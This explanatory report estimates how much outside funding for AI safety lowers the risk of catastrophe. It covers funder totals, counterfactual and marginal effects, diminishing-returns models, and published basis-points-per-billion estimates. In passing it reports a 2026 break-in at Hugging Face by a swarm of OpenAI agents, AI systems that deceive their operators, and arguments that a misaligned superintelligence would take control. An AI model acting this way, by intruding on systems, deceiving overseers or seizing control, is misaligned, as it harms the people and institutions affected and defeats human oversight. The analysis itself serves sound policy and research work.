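# Does outside money and effort change the odds that advanced AI goes well?

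## What the question means and how much money is involved

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Customers pay for the products, investors expect much larger profits later, and no company wants to fall behind its rivals. Many researchers, including some who run these companies, think that sufficiently powerful AI could end in disaster, either because people lose control of it or because somebody uses it to build a weapon. For about a decade, a few philanthropists have paid for work meant to lower that risk, and several governments have joined them. The question is how much this outside money and effort changes the probability that advanced AI goes well. Some people think it does a great deal per dollar, others think it does hardly anything, and a third group thinks part of it does harm, because research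 that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them easier to sell.

### The terms

The *default path* is how AI would develop, and how much safety work people would do, without the added resources in question. It already includes some safety work. For example, a company that wants to sell an AI agent to a bank has to stop the agent from emptying the accounts, and will pay for that research even without charitable funding. The worry is that companies will underfund work that protects everybody but earns them little. Observer quotes Cari Tuna, who funds AI safety with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as saying that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful, but "there aren't comparable incentives" to make sure that it enters the world safely.

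The default path also depends on who is asking. For a donor with $10 million to give, it includes everything other donors will do anyway, which someone judging whether safety philanthropy as a whole has been worthwhile would leave out.

A *good outcome* means that advanced AI arrives without *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including loss of control to AI. This is a low bar. If AI threw millions out of work and caused ten years of political turmoil, the outcome would still count as good as long as people recovered and remained in charge. It probably would not count as good if everyone lived in comfort under AI systems that nobody could ever overrule.

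The *counterfactual effect* of some money is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, is funded largely by grants from Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field. In July 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but even if he is right, the counterfactual effect of the grants is smaller than the full value of Redwood's analysis, because OpenAI might have hired somebody else and some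 of Redwood's researchers would have done safety work elsewhere.

The *marginal effect* is the effect of a little more effort on top of what people already spend. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its staff have now recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Because returns usually diminish, the last $10 million of the new grant may add rather little even if Redwood's earlier grants were excellent value. A donor deciding what to do next needs to know the marginal effect, but most stories about successful grants concern the average.

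Two measures of success are easy to confuse. A *relative risk reduction* is the share of a risk that some effort removes; an *absolute* reduction is the fall in the probability itself. The two are linked by a multiplication:

absolute reduction = starting risk × relative reduction

If a research programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point and the relative reduction is 5%. If the chance started at 2%, the same relative reduction would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Because plausible effects are small, people often state them in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. A fall from 20% to 19.9% is ten basis points. If that fall cost a billion dollars, the spending reduced the risk by ten *basis points per billion*, which is the most convenient unit for comparing estimates.

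### How high the risk is to start with

Every such estimate therefore starts from a guess at the probability of catastrophe, and prominent people's guesses are high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. These guesses are no substitute for a survey, because they cover different events, only Hubinger's has a date, and all come from people who became known partly for voicing the concern. Ghaffary's *Silicon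 Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that critics often dismiss such predictions as marketing, or as a way to invite regulation that suits the industry's leaders. A programme that removes a twentieth of the risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by 50 to 125 basis points if one accepts the range from 10% to 25%, but by only half a basis point if one thinks the risk is one in a thousand.

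### What the money buys

The first use is technical safety research, which covers ways to make AI systems do what people intend (known as alignment), test whether they do, and contain them if they don't. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving leads work on rigorous methods of alignment. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into the subject.

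That second grant is partly field-building, meaning spending to increase the number or skill of people working on a problem. Most field-building happens at a much smaller scale. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, averaging about $7,000 each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders and their grants.

Money also goes to policy research and advocacy, such as drafting liability rules for AI companies or arguing for them in Washington. Some donors also want to change the speed or direction of AI development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lists speed limits, off-switches and certification of data centres among the things worth funding. Changing the direction can mean building a different kind of AI. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build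 a system that monitors and limits other AI systems.

The boundaries leak. A group that measures what AI systems can do is doing technical work, and its results end up in legislation.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder, and most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. By its own account, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Grantees will probably spend much less than $1 billion of its money this year, because some grants cover several years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three years, and the Redwood money covers two. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time, not money.

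Manifund's digest lists the other funders alongside it. The figures are a mix of published totals, targets and best guesses, and the last column contains notes on the weak points.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own 2025 figure, on a different definition, is $351M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | A guess; no list of AI resilience grants by 1 November |
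| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit that covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target; it had raised over $60M by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | New; Tallinn and Moskovitz both contribute |
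| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Some pass on money from the larger ones |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Without the three shakiest entries for 2026 (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic), the 2026 total is about $1.3 billion, still more than double the 2025 total. These totals aren't directly comparable with a count of 2024 safety grants, built from funders' public databases, that came to only about $111 million. Comparing them would overstate the growth as seventeenfold in two years, because the count attributed $63.6 million to Open Philanthropy, while Coefficient now reports $168 million for the same year under a wider heading. Coefficient's own series is a safer guide and shows a sixfold rise.

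The OpenAI Foundation's headline number is much larger than the others, but most of that money is not for AI safety. The foundation is the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion when Observer reported on it in March 2026. It disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced at least $1 billion over the following year for disease research, jobs and the economy, community programmes and AI resilience. Only AI resilience overlaps with AI safety, and only partly. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, divides it into defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. In June the programme was finalising grants of more than $130 million. If model safety took an equal quarter of that, it would get about $33 million. Work on pandemics and cybersecurity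 can also prevent catastrophe, so the relevant amount is larger than that quarter, but still far below $1 billion.

Governments also provide money, which Manifund's table leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and its first round backed 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Canada and Germany gave much more to LawZero in September 2026, a total of C$300 million, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Part of it will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada.

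The company money in the British fund makes it hard to define "outside" money. The effect of such money depends on whether the work would have happened anyway. A grant from OpenAI to an independent university group may well pay for work that OpenAI would never have done in-house. It may also replace money that OpenAI would have spent on its own safety staff, in which case the net addition is smaller than the grant.

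Critics add up the same funding for a different purpose. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Fortune (2025) gives her total as more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted founder of the FTX exchange, Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited the work as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. The total isn't comparable with the annual figures above, because it spans many years and includes efforts to study existential risk as well as to mitigate it. It does show that the money comes from very few people, and Manifund's table confirms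 this, since Moskovitz is the source of the money in three of its rows.

That may change. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public when Berger spoke to Smith in late August 2026, and many of their founders and employees intend to give money away. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger reasoned that spending a tenth of that each year would come to "$40-ish billion" a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly calls this a modelled projection, not a commitment. It depends on the listings and on share prices afterwards, and 10% a year is a fast payout. It also covers every charitable cause. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, by the Giving USA Foundation's count in Fortune (2026), so the new money would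 add about 6% to the total. But AI safety is a small field, and even 5% of the $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how much might pass through Coefficient.

These sums are tiny beside what the industry spends on computing. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. With a fifth company included, the total for the year could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend more in a day than the generous estimate of safety giving for the whole year, $1.85 billion.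 Their expected spending for the full year is about 400 times that estimate.

The comparison is rough. Capital expenditure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI chips. It excludes what OpenAI and Anthropic pay to rent computing power, though much of that rent goes to these same four companies. The safety figure leaves out government grants and everything the AI companies spend on safety themselves. A small share also doesn't show whether an extra dollar does much. Safety money may be too little to shift an industry of this size, or a field so small may still have cheap and valuable work that nobody has funded.

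## How extra effort turns into a change in probability

A donor cannot buy a lower probability of catastrophe directly. The money pays for work, and the work may produce something useful, such as a way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its operators. AI companies or governments then have to use it, and it has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A common way to estimate the effect is to put a number on each step and multiply:

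fall in probability = share of the money that adds new work × chance that the work succeeds × chance that developers adopt the result × fall in probability if they do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor puts $100 million into the deception detector. Half of the money pays for work that would not otherwise happen, the work has a 20% chance of success, developers have a 30% chance of adopting the result, and adoption would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Multiplying these together gives an expected reduction of 0.06 percentage points, or six basis points. Now suppose the detector doubles the cost of running a model, so that the chance of adoption is only 1%. The reduction falls to a fifth of a basis point. Even if the research were certain to succeed, the reduction would be only one basis point. More money for the research would then be nearly useless,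 but money spent on making the detector cheaper could do a lot.

Competition can push adoption that low even when developers believe in the danger. Carl Shulman, who has long written about catastrophic risks, thinks that without rivals, most AI company leaders who expect to build systems smarter than people would want a year or two for safety testing first. With rivals, each company weighs only the risk it adds to the risk the others already create, and falling behind can bankrupt it.

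Coefficient Giving uses the same arithmetic outside AI, as in its example of a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators must validate the scanner, countries with a serious lead problem must use it, and their use must reduce the lead in paint on the market. The funder multiplies its best guesses for these steps and expects the project to remove 0.16% of the world's lead burden for $350,000. It can check such guesses against records of how regulators behaved before and how much harm lead does. Nobody has comparable records for the last factor in the AI version, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

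The multiplication is only right if each number assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, if researchers show in the laboratory that a leading model lies to its makers, adoption of a remedy becomes more likely, so an estimate of the chance of adoption that doesn't assume this success will be too low. Long chains also tend to leave out other routes to the same end. For instance, a technique may fail in the laboratory it was meant for, but working on it may train the person who later gets it right. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, treats such estimates as one input among several. According to its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, staff also weigh a grantee's track record and benefits that they can't easily quantify.

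### Displacement

Displacement happens when a grant pays for something that somebody else would have funded. Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $10 million, and a second funder then withholds $6 million it had planned to give. The laboratory is only $4 million better off. Whether the other $6 million is lost to safety work depends on the second funder. Another philanthropist will probably give it to the next-best safety project, so little is lost, but an AI company may spend it on chips.

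How a donor counts money and lives can change the estimate a good deal. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, gives an imaginary example in which a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills. This causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. Dividing all the money by all the lives gives $10 per life, which is how GiveWell counted in 2011. Counting only what the charity changed, its $5,000 saved an extra 750 lives, at $6.67 each. The charity in this example drew in other money instead of displacing it, but a donor to AI safety also has to subtract what would have happened without the donation.

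Work can also displace later work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who wrote a series of papers on research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that research that nobody does now will probably get done later. The average value of research in a field therefore overstates what an extra project adds. The project's contribution is how much further ahead it puts the field at each later date. In AI safety, this head start matters most if powerful AI arrives before later researchers would have done the same work.

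Early work can also lead to more work later, because it attracts people and money. In one of the two models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field grows exponentially and that its growth depends on its size. Under this assumption, adding 1% to the total work done so far makes the total at every later date 1% higher. He considers the assumption extreme, as he does the opposite assumption that work today has no influence on later work.

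How much displacement to expect depends on whether AI companies and governments would eventually do the same work as safety philanthropists. Shulman thinks that in many cases they wouldn't, because people who focus on catastrophic risks try whole categories of work that the wider world ignores, and the returns to this work diminish separately. He draws a parallel with pandemics, where Congress turned down the Biden administration's request for a prevention programme even after Covid-19. That is some evidence that public attention doesn't automatically crowd out philanthropy. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which have commercial reasons to do some of the work themselves.

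### Logarithmic returns

The chance that extra work succeeds depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in which spending achieves nothing until it reaches a problem's fixed difficulty, at which point the problem is completely solved. As a rough test, he counts people as deeply ignorant of the difficulty if they put no more than 30% probability on any tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion.

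The simplest distribution for such a case is flat on a logarithmic scale. A difficulty between $10 million and $100 million is then as likely as one between $1 billion and $10 billion. If *a* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *b* the highest, the chance of having solved the problem after spending *x* is

chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

and the chance that one more dollar solves it is the slope of that curve:

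marginal chance = 1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

Suppose the difficulty could lie anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The range contains about 20 doublings, so each doubling of total spending adds about five percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. The chance added by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so a dollar on top of $10 billion adds a tenth as much as a dollar on top of $1 billion.

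These are the chances before any work begins. If the field has spent $1 billion without solving the problem, we can rule out the cases where that much or less would have been enough. Only about 13 doublings remain up to $10 trillion, so the next doubling has about a 7.5% chance of success. This update assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one, which is doubtful for alignment because a method may work on today's systems and fail on stronger ones.

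Cotton-Barratt also gets 1/*x* from a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for quantities of unknown scale, so the result does not depend on the flat distribution. It breaks down when we know something about the difficulty. If a project cannot start without training a large model, spending less than the cost of training one gives it no chance of success. If a slow but certain method exists at a known price, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that price.

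Cotton-Barratt argues that the results of a research field with many problems should grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. He assumes that the problems' difficulties span several factors of ten, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Drug development in the United States offers some historical support. The number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this pattern may have other causes.

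Two of his caveats matter for AI safety. If one breakthrough in alignment is worth more than all the others together, the third assumption fails and progress will come in a jump. The approximation is also least accurate for fields that are just starting or nearly finished. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of scientific contributors, which found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns closer to a square root in new ones. With square-root returns, a tenfold rise in spending cuts the effect of an extra dollar by a factor of about three, compared with ten under logarithmic returns. AI safety is a young field, so its returns may be falling more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies.

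### A fixed share of the risk per doubling

Shulman turned this reasoning into a rule that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Using the rule requires only one guess about difficulty, which is the size of that share. Suppose the risk is 20% and each doubling removes 5% of it, or one percentage point. If the field has already spent $1 billion, another $100 million is about 0.14 of a doubling and lowers the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. If the field has already spent $10 billion, the same $100 million lowers the risk by only about 0.014 percentage points.

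AI safety is probably somewhere between those two cases. The philanthropic totals for 2025 and 2026 in Manifund's table come to about $2.4 billion, and another $100 million on top of that would buy about six basis points. But the 1/*x* rule, as Cotton-Barratt applies it, counts everything that people will spend before they need the solution, including money that has not arrived yet. A donor who expects $10 billion of safety spending before powerful AI arrives should use the lower figure, 1.4 basis points, unless early work has some special advantage. The Anthropic and OpenAI share sales therefore also matter for grants made today, because a large inflow of money later would lower the value of an extra dollar now. Cotton-Barratt warns that his models depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change their conclusions.

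Shulman proposed the rule in 2022, in a comment on Jordan Taylor's model of the expected impact of a career in AI safety. Taylor had guessed that the whole field had a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise go wrong, and divided that by the number of people in it. For a field of 1,000, that gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance. Shulman objected that this is the average effect, not the marginal one, since 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. He suggested that each doubling of effort, adjusted for quality, might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. At 5%, adding one person to a field of 1,000 removes about 1/14,000 of the risk. The difference is modest, as Shulman expected, and Taylor added a correction to the model.

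*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) presents a newer version of the model for a first-year student deciding on a career. It multiplies the risk of catastrophe, a 5% reduction per doubling, the researcher's likely output and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. The 30% is a guess, and Hazem found no measurement behind the 5% either. Hazem concluded that a safety career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that Hazem had misquoted the group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe as 0.75%, when the published figure was 25%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, this correction multiplies the value of the safety work by about 33. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions would imply, which seems right.

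Commenters on that post also raised the more basic problem that safety work may increase the risk. Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise. Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would change little, since a 10% reduction per doubling would become 8% on average. But if harm were as likely as benefit, the expected effect would be zero at any budget. Dickens replied that adjusting the model matters less than having a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it.

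### The S-shaped curve

Under a fixed share per doubling, one doubling removes 5% of the risk whether the risk is 20% or 99%. Under an S-shaped curve, that share depends on the starting risk. The curve is usually expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, so the same step in log-odds changes the probability much less there than in the middle. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 52.5%, but a 5% chance only to 5.5% and a 95% chance only to 95.5%.

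A small change to Cotton-Barratt's assumptions produces the S-shape. If the likely difficulties form a bell curve on the logarithmic scale instead of a flat line, each doubling of spending raises the chance of success a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. Logarithmic returns approximate the middle of the S.

The cost of a push of 0.1 depends on the width of the bell. If the bell is just wide enough to pass the 30% test, and has the shape that matches log-odds exactly, the push takes about 20% more total effort. For a field that has spent $1 billion and has an 80% chance of success, about $200 million would reduce the risk by 155 basis points. Shulman's rule with 5% per doubling gives a reduction of about 26 basis points for the same money. The sixfold gap comes entirely from assumptions about difficulty. The lower figure makes more sense if much of the risk comes from things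 that research can't fix, such as a government that ignores the results.

### Too hard, or not needed

Two groups at opposite ends of this curve think extra alignment research changes little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe the chance of success is close to zero on the present course. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems by training them and cannot choose or check the goals a system ends up with. In their view, an AI much smarter than people, with goals even somewhat different from ours, would have both the motive and the ability to take control. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it, so alignment has to work on the first real attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's field to alchemy and think no amount of money would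 turn it into a mature science in time.

Yudkowsky had set out much of this view before the book. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises it as a claim that nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, and advice to maximise humanity's log-odds of survival anyway. Log-odds are a sensible way to measure progress for someone who starts near zero, because a real contribution still shows up. But the resulting change in probability is small. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds about 0.1 percentage points to a 1% chance of success, compared with about 2.5 points to a 50% chance.

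Critics reply that developers can learn from weaker systems before the first real attempt. Developers are already training systems that deceive or misbehave in small ways, and they can study and correct those failures before systems become powerful enough to take over. AI systems can also do part of the research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weaker systems may stop applying once a system is powerful enough to take over. Experiments on current models can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether their results carry over to more powerful ones. Near-certainty in either direction seems hard to justify, and a donor without it has some reason to fund the research.

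Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, with monitoring of the chips needed to train it, so they still favour spending on public persuasion, diplomacy and ways to verify an agreement. Ordinary safety work may even set back that goal. In a comment on Hazem's post, Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part is making one's impact positive at all. Useless work still takes up attention, and exaggerated claims of progress encourage people to believe the problem is under control.

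Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are at the other end. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time for laws, liability, insurance and ordinary engineering to respond. They also argue that a company would not give an important job to an AI system that had failed at smaller ones, and that people can control a system without perfectly aligning it, by restricting its access, auditing it and keeping others ready to step in. On this view, most of the protective work would happen by default. Narayanan and Kapoor think numerical estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, so any position given to them on the curve is an interpretation of their view. If the risk were one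 in a thousand, a push of 0.1 would remove about one basis point.

The main reply is that slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow down the AI companies. They can use their strongest systems in their own research and on their own computers long before a regulator sees those systems, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports those who doubt that existing controls are adequate, but the outside investigation of it is the kind of institutional response Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if it relied partly on philanthropy.

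Narayanan and Kapoor would also fund resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, and better evidence about how people use AI and where it fails. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because concentrating it could create a single point of failure. They could therefore see the kind of treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want as harmful.

A donor unsure which of these groups is right should calculate the gain at each possible probability of success and then average the gains, rather than average the probabilities first, because the push acts on whichever probability is correct. Suppose the donor gives equal weight to a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of success. A push of 0.1 would add about half a percentage point at 5% or 95% and 2.5 points at 50%, for an average gain of 1.15 points. Averaging the probabilities first would give 50%, and so a gain of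 2.5 points, which is too high. More than 70% of the average gain comes from the 50% case, in which both groups are wrong.

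## Published estimates of what a billion dollars buys

People have been estimating the effect of AI safety spending since at least 2009, when very few researchers worked on the problem. Converted to basis points per billion dollars, their estimates range from a hundredth of a basis point to more than ten thousand. All of them are based on guesses rather than measurements, so a comparison should focus on those guesses.

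### Lives per dollar

Anna Salamon presented one of the first of these estimates at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. She worked for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, its co-founder, copied out the inputs from her slide in an online exchange, *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. Salamon estimated an 80% chance that people would eventually build AI, 80% that AI without safeguards would kill everyone, 40% that people would manage to build safeguards, and 30% that current work would be the reason they managed. The product, just under 8%, is the chance that current work saves the world. The slide gave it as 7%, and The New Atlantis (2009) mistook it for the risk from AI in its coverage of the talk.

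With about 7 billion people alive, that comes to some 500 million lives in expectation. Salamon divided them by the effort involved and got "something like 800 lives" per $100, according to a transcript quoted under a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011). In basis points per billion:

8 lives per dollar × 1 billion dollars = 8 billion lives

8 billion lives ÷ 7 billion people = 1.14, or about 11,400 basis points

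A probability cannot fall by more than 10,000 basis points, so this rate can hold only for sums smaller than a billion dollars. At eight lives per dollar, saving 500 million lives would cost about $65 million, which must be roughly what Salamon assumed the whole effort would cost. Her figure is therefore an average over the entire programme, in which the last dollar counts as much as the first.

The 30% is the weakest input. A critic in the exchange objected that a donor would have to believe that humanity's survival depends on the funded organisation. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, because anyone who solved the problem later would probably owe something to the institute's work. But if somebody else would have found a solution in time anyway, the counterfactual effect is zero, however much they borrowed from that work.

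Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said the bargain seemed robust. She later said that her estimate had fallen but was still high, and that she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another early post, uses a different method and reaches an even higher estimate, 30,000 basis points per billion dollars. It assumes a 10% risk from AI, and that a hundred good papers at $100,000 each would persuade the 30% of AI researchers who don't yet take safety seriously but could be convinced. If the risk falls in proportion to the researchers persuaded, $10 million reduces it by three percentage points. The post converts this to a little over two lives per dollar, but its inputs give 21. The writer was suspicious of the model as soon as they saw the result.

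In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought the true figure for it was probably zero and might be negative. The institute wanted a theory of how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit people. Karnofsky saw a more than 90% chance that the theory would turn out to be irrelevant, because AI would develop in ways nobody had foreseen. If it did have an effect, he expected it to raise the risk. The institute was preparing for an AI that acts on its own, whereas most software works like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves a person to drive. Karnofsky thought that launching an AI that acts on its own would probably end in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goals.

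AI companies have since built many agents, so his comparison of AI to Google Maps no longer describes AI well. They built them without using the institute's theory, which fits his expectation that the theory would not matter much.

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky rejects it too, and said he would disown Salamon's talk if it gave the project no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He added that one dollar in any large effort can only add a tiny probability of success, which he considers fine as long as the whole effort has a decent chance.

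### A starting risk times a share

Most later estimates simply multiply a starting risk by the share of it that some amount of money would remove.

In "The case for strong longtermism" (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the best actions today are the best mainly because of their effects on the far future. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least a tenth of a basis point (0.001 percentage points). Greaves and MacAskill chose conservative figures for both inputs because their argument needed only a minimum, so the result shouldn't be read as their best guess.

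Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asked whether preventing extinction is worth the money if only people alive today count. He assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes over a century is 1% and that spending $1 billion every year would lower it to 0.99%. Over the century, that is $100 billion for one basis point, or 0.01 basis points per billion. Lewis took the spending assumption from a paper on biological risks and considered his inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on extinction risk.

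Readers of his post replied with much higher figures. One had helped to build the Causal Networks Model at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In that model, 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut existential risk from 7% to 6%. At £50,000 per researcher-year, that would cost £5 billion, which works out to a reduction of about 15 basis points per billion dollars. The same reader thought in retrospect that the model was ten to a hundred times too optimistic, and said its cost of reducing risk was "just pulled from the air". Another reader supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra billion dollars would remove 1% of that risk, or ten basis points, but said they were probably less optimistic than this calculation.

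A third figure comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that spent 2017 deciding how to give away £10,000. According to a comment on Lewis, the group calculated how much £10,000 would have to lower existential risk to do as much good as the same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. The answer was 0.00000004 percentage points, or about 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. This is a break-even point, so a donor still has to judge whether AI safety work beats it.

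In a 2021 simulation, David Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a global loss of electricity and industry, for example after an extreme solar storm. With inputs taken partly from a poll at an effective altruism conference, they were 88% confident that the thirty-millionth dollar spent on this preparation would do more for the long-term future than money for AI safety. With inputs from one of the team, they were 50% confident. Denkenberger runs an organisation that works on this kind of preparation. These percentages express confidence that one use of money is better than the other, so they can't be converted into basis points per billion.

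### Prices and last dollars

In November 2021 the researcher Linchuan Zhang asked others in effective altruism how much the movement should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Zhang counted any permanent loss of more than half of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million, leaned towards $300 million if the opportunity was urgent, and leaned against $1 billion.

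Zhang thought $100 million was a price worth paying to reduce risk by one basis point, which corresponds to ten basis points per billion. People later quoted the figure as if it were the cost of reducing risk. Somebody willing to pay $100 million for a basis point may be able to buy one for $20 million, or may find no way to buy one. Zhang's figure is closer to the question in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

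Some of the replies did estimate what money buys. One respondent considered what would happen if the movement lost some or all of the roughly $50 billion it then expected to have. The respondent put the risk over the next century at 10% with all the money, 10.13% with $2 billion less, and 17% with none. The same beliefs therefore support two figures for the risk reduction per billion dollars: 6.5 basis points for the last $2 billion, and an average of 14 for the whole $50 billion.

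Another respondent first estimated $50 million per basis point for well-directed money and $100 million for the movement's spending on the long-term future as a whole. Taking $100 million away from that spending in exchange for one basis point then seemed a bad trade, so the respondent halved both estimates. That put well-directed money at $25 million per basis point, or 40 basis points per billion dollars. At the high end, a respondent who thought the movement had plenty of money but lacked other things guessed $1 billion per basis point. Zhang warned in 2022 that the original figures weren't robust and that there were more reasons to expect the true cost to be higher than lower.

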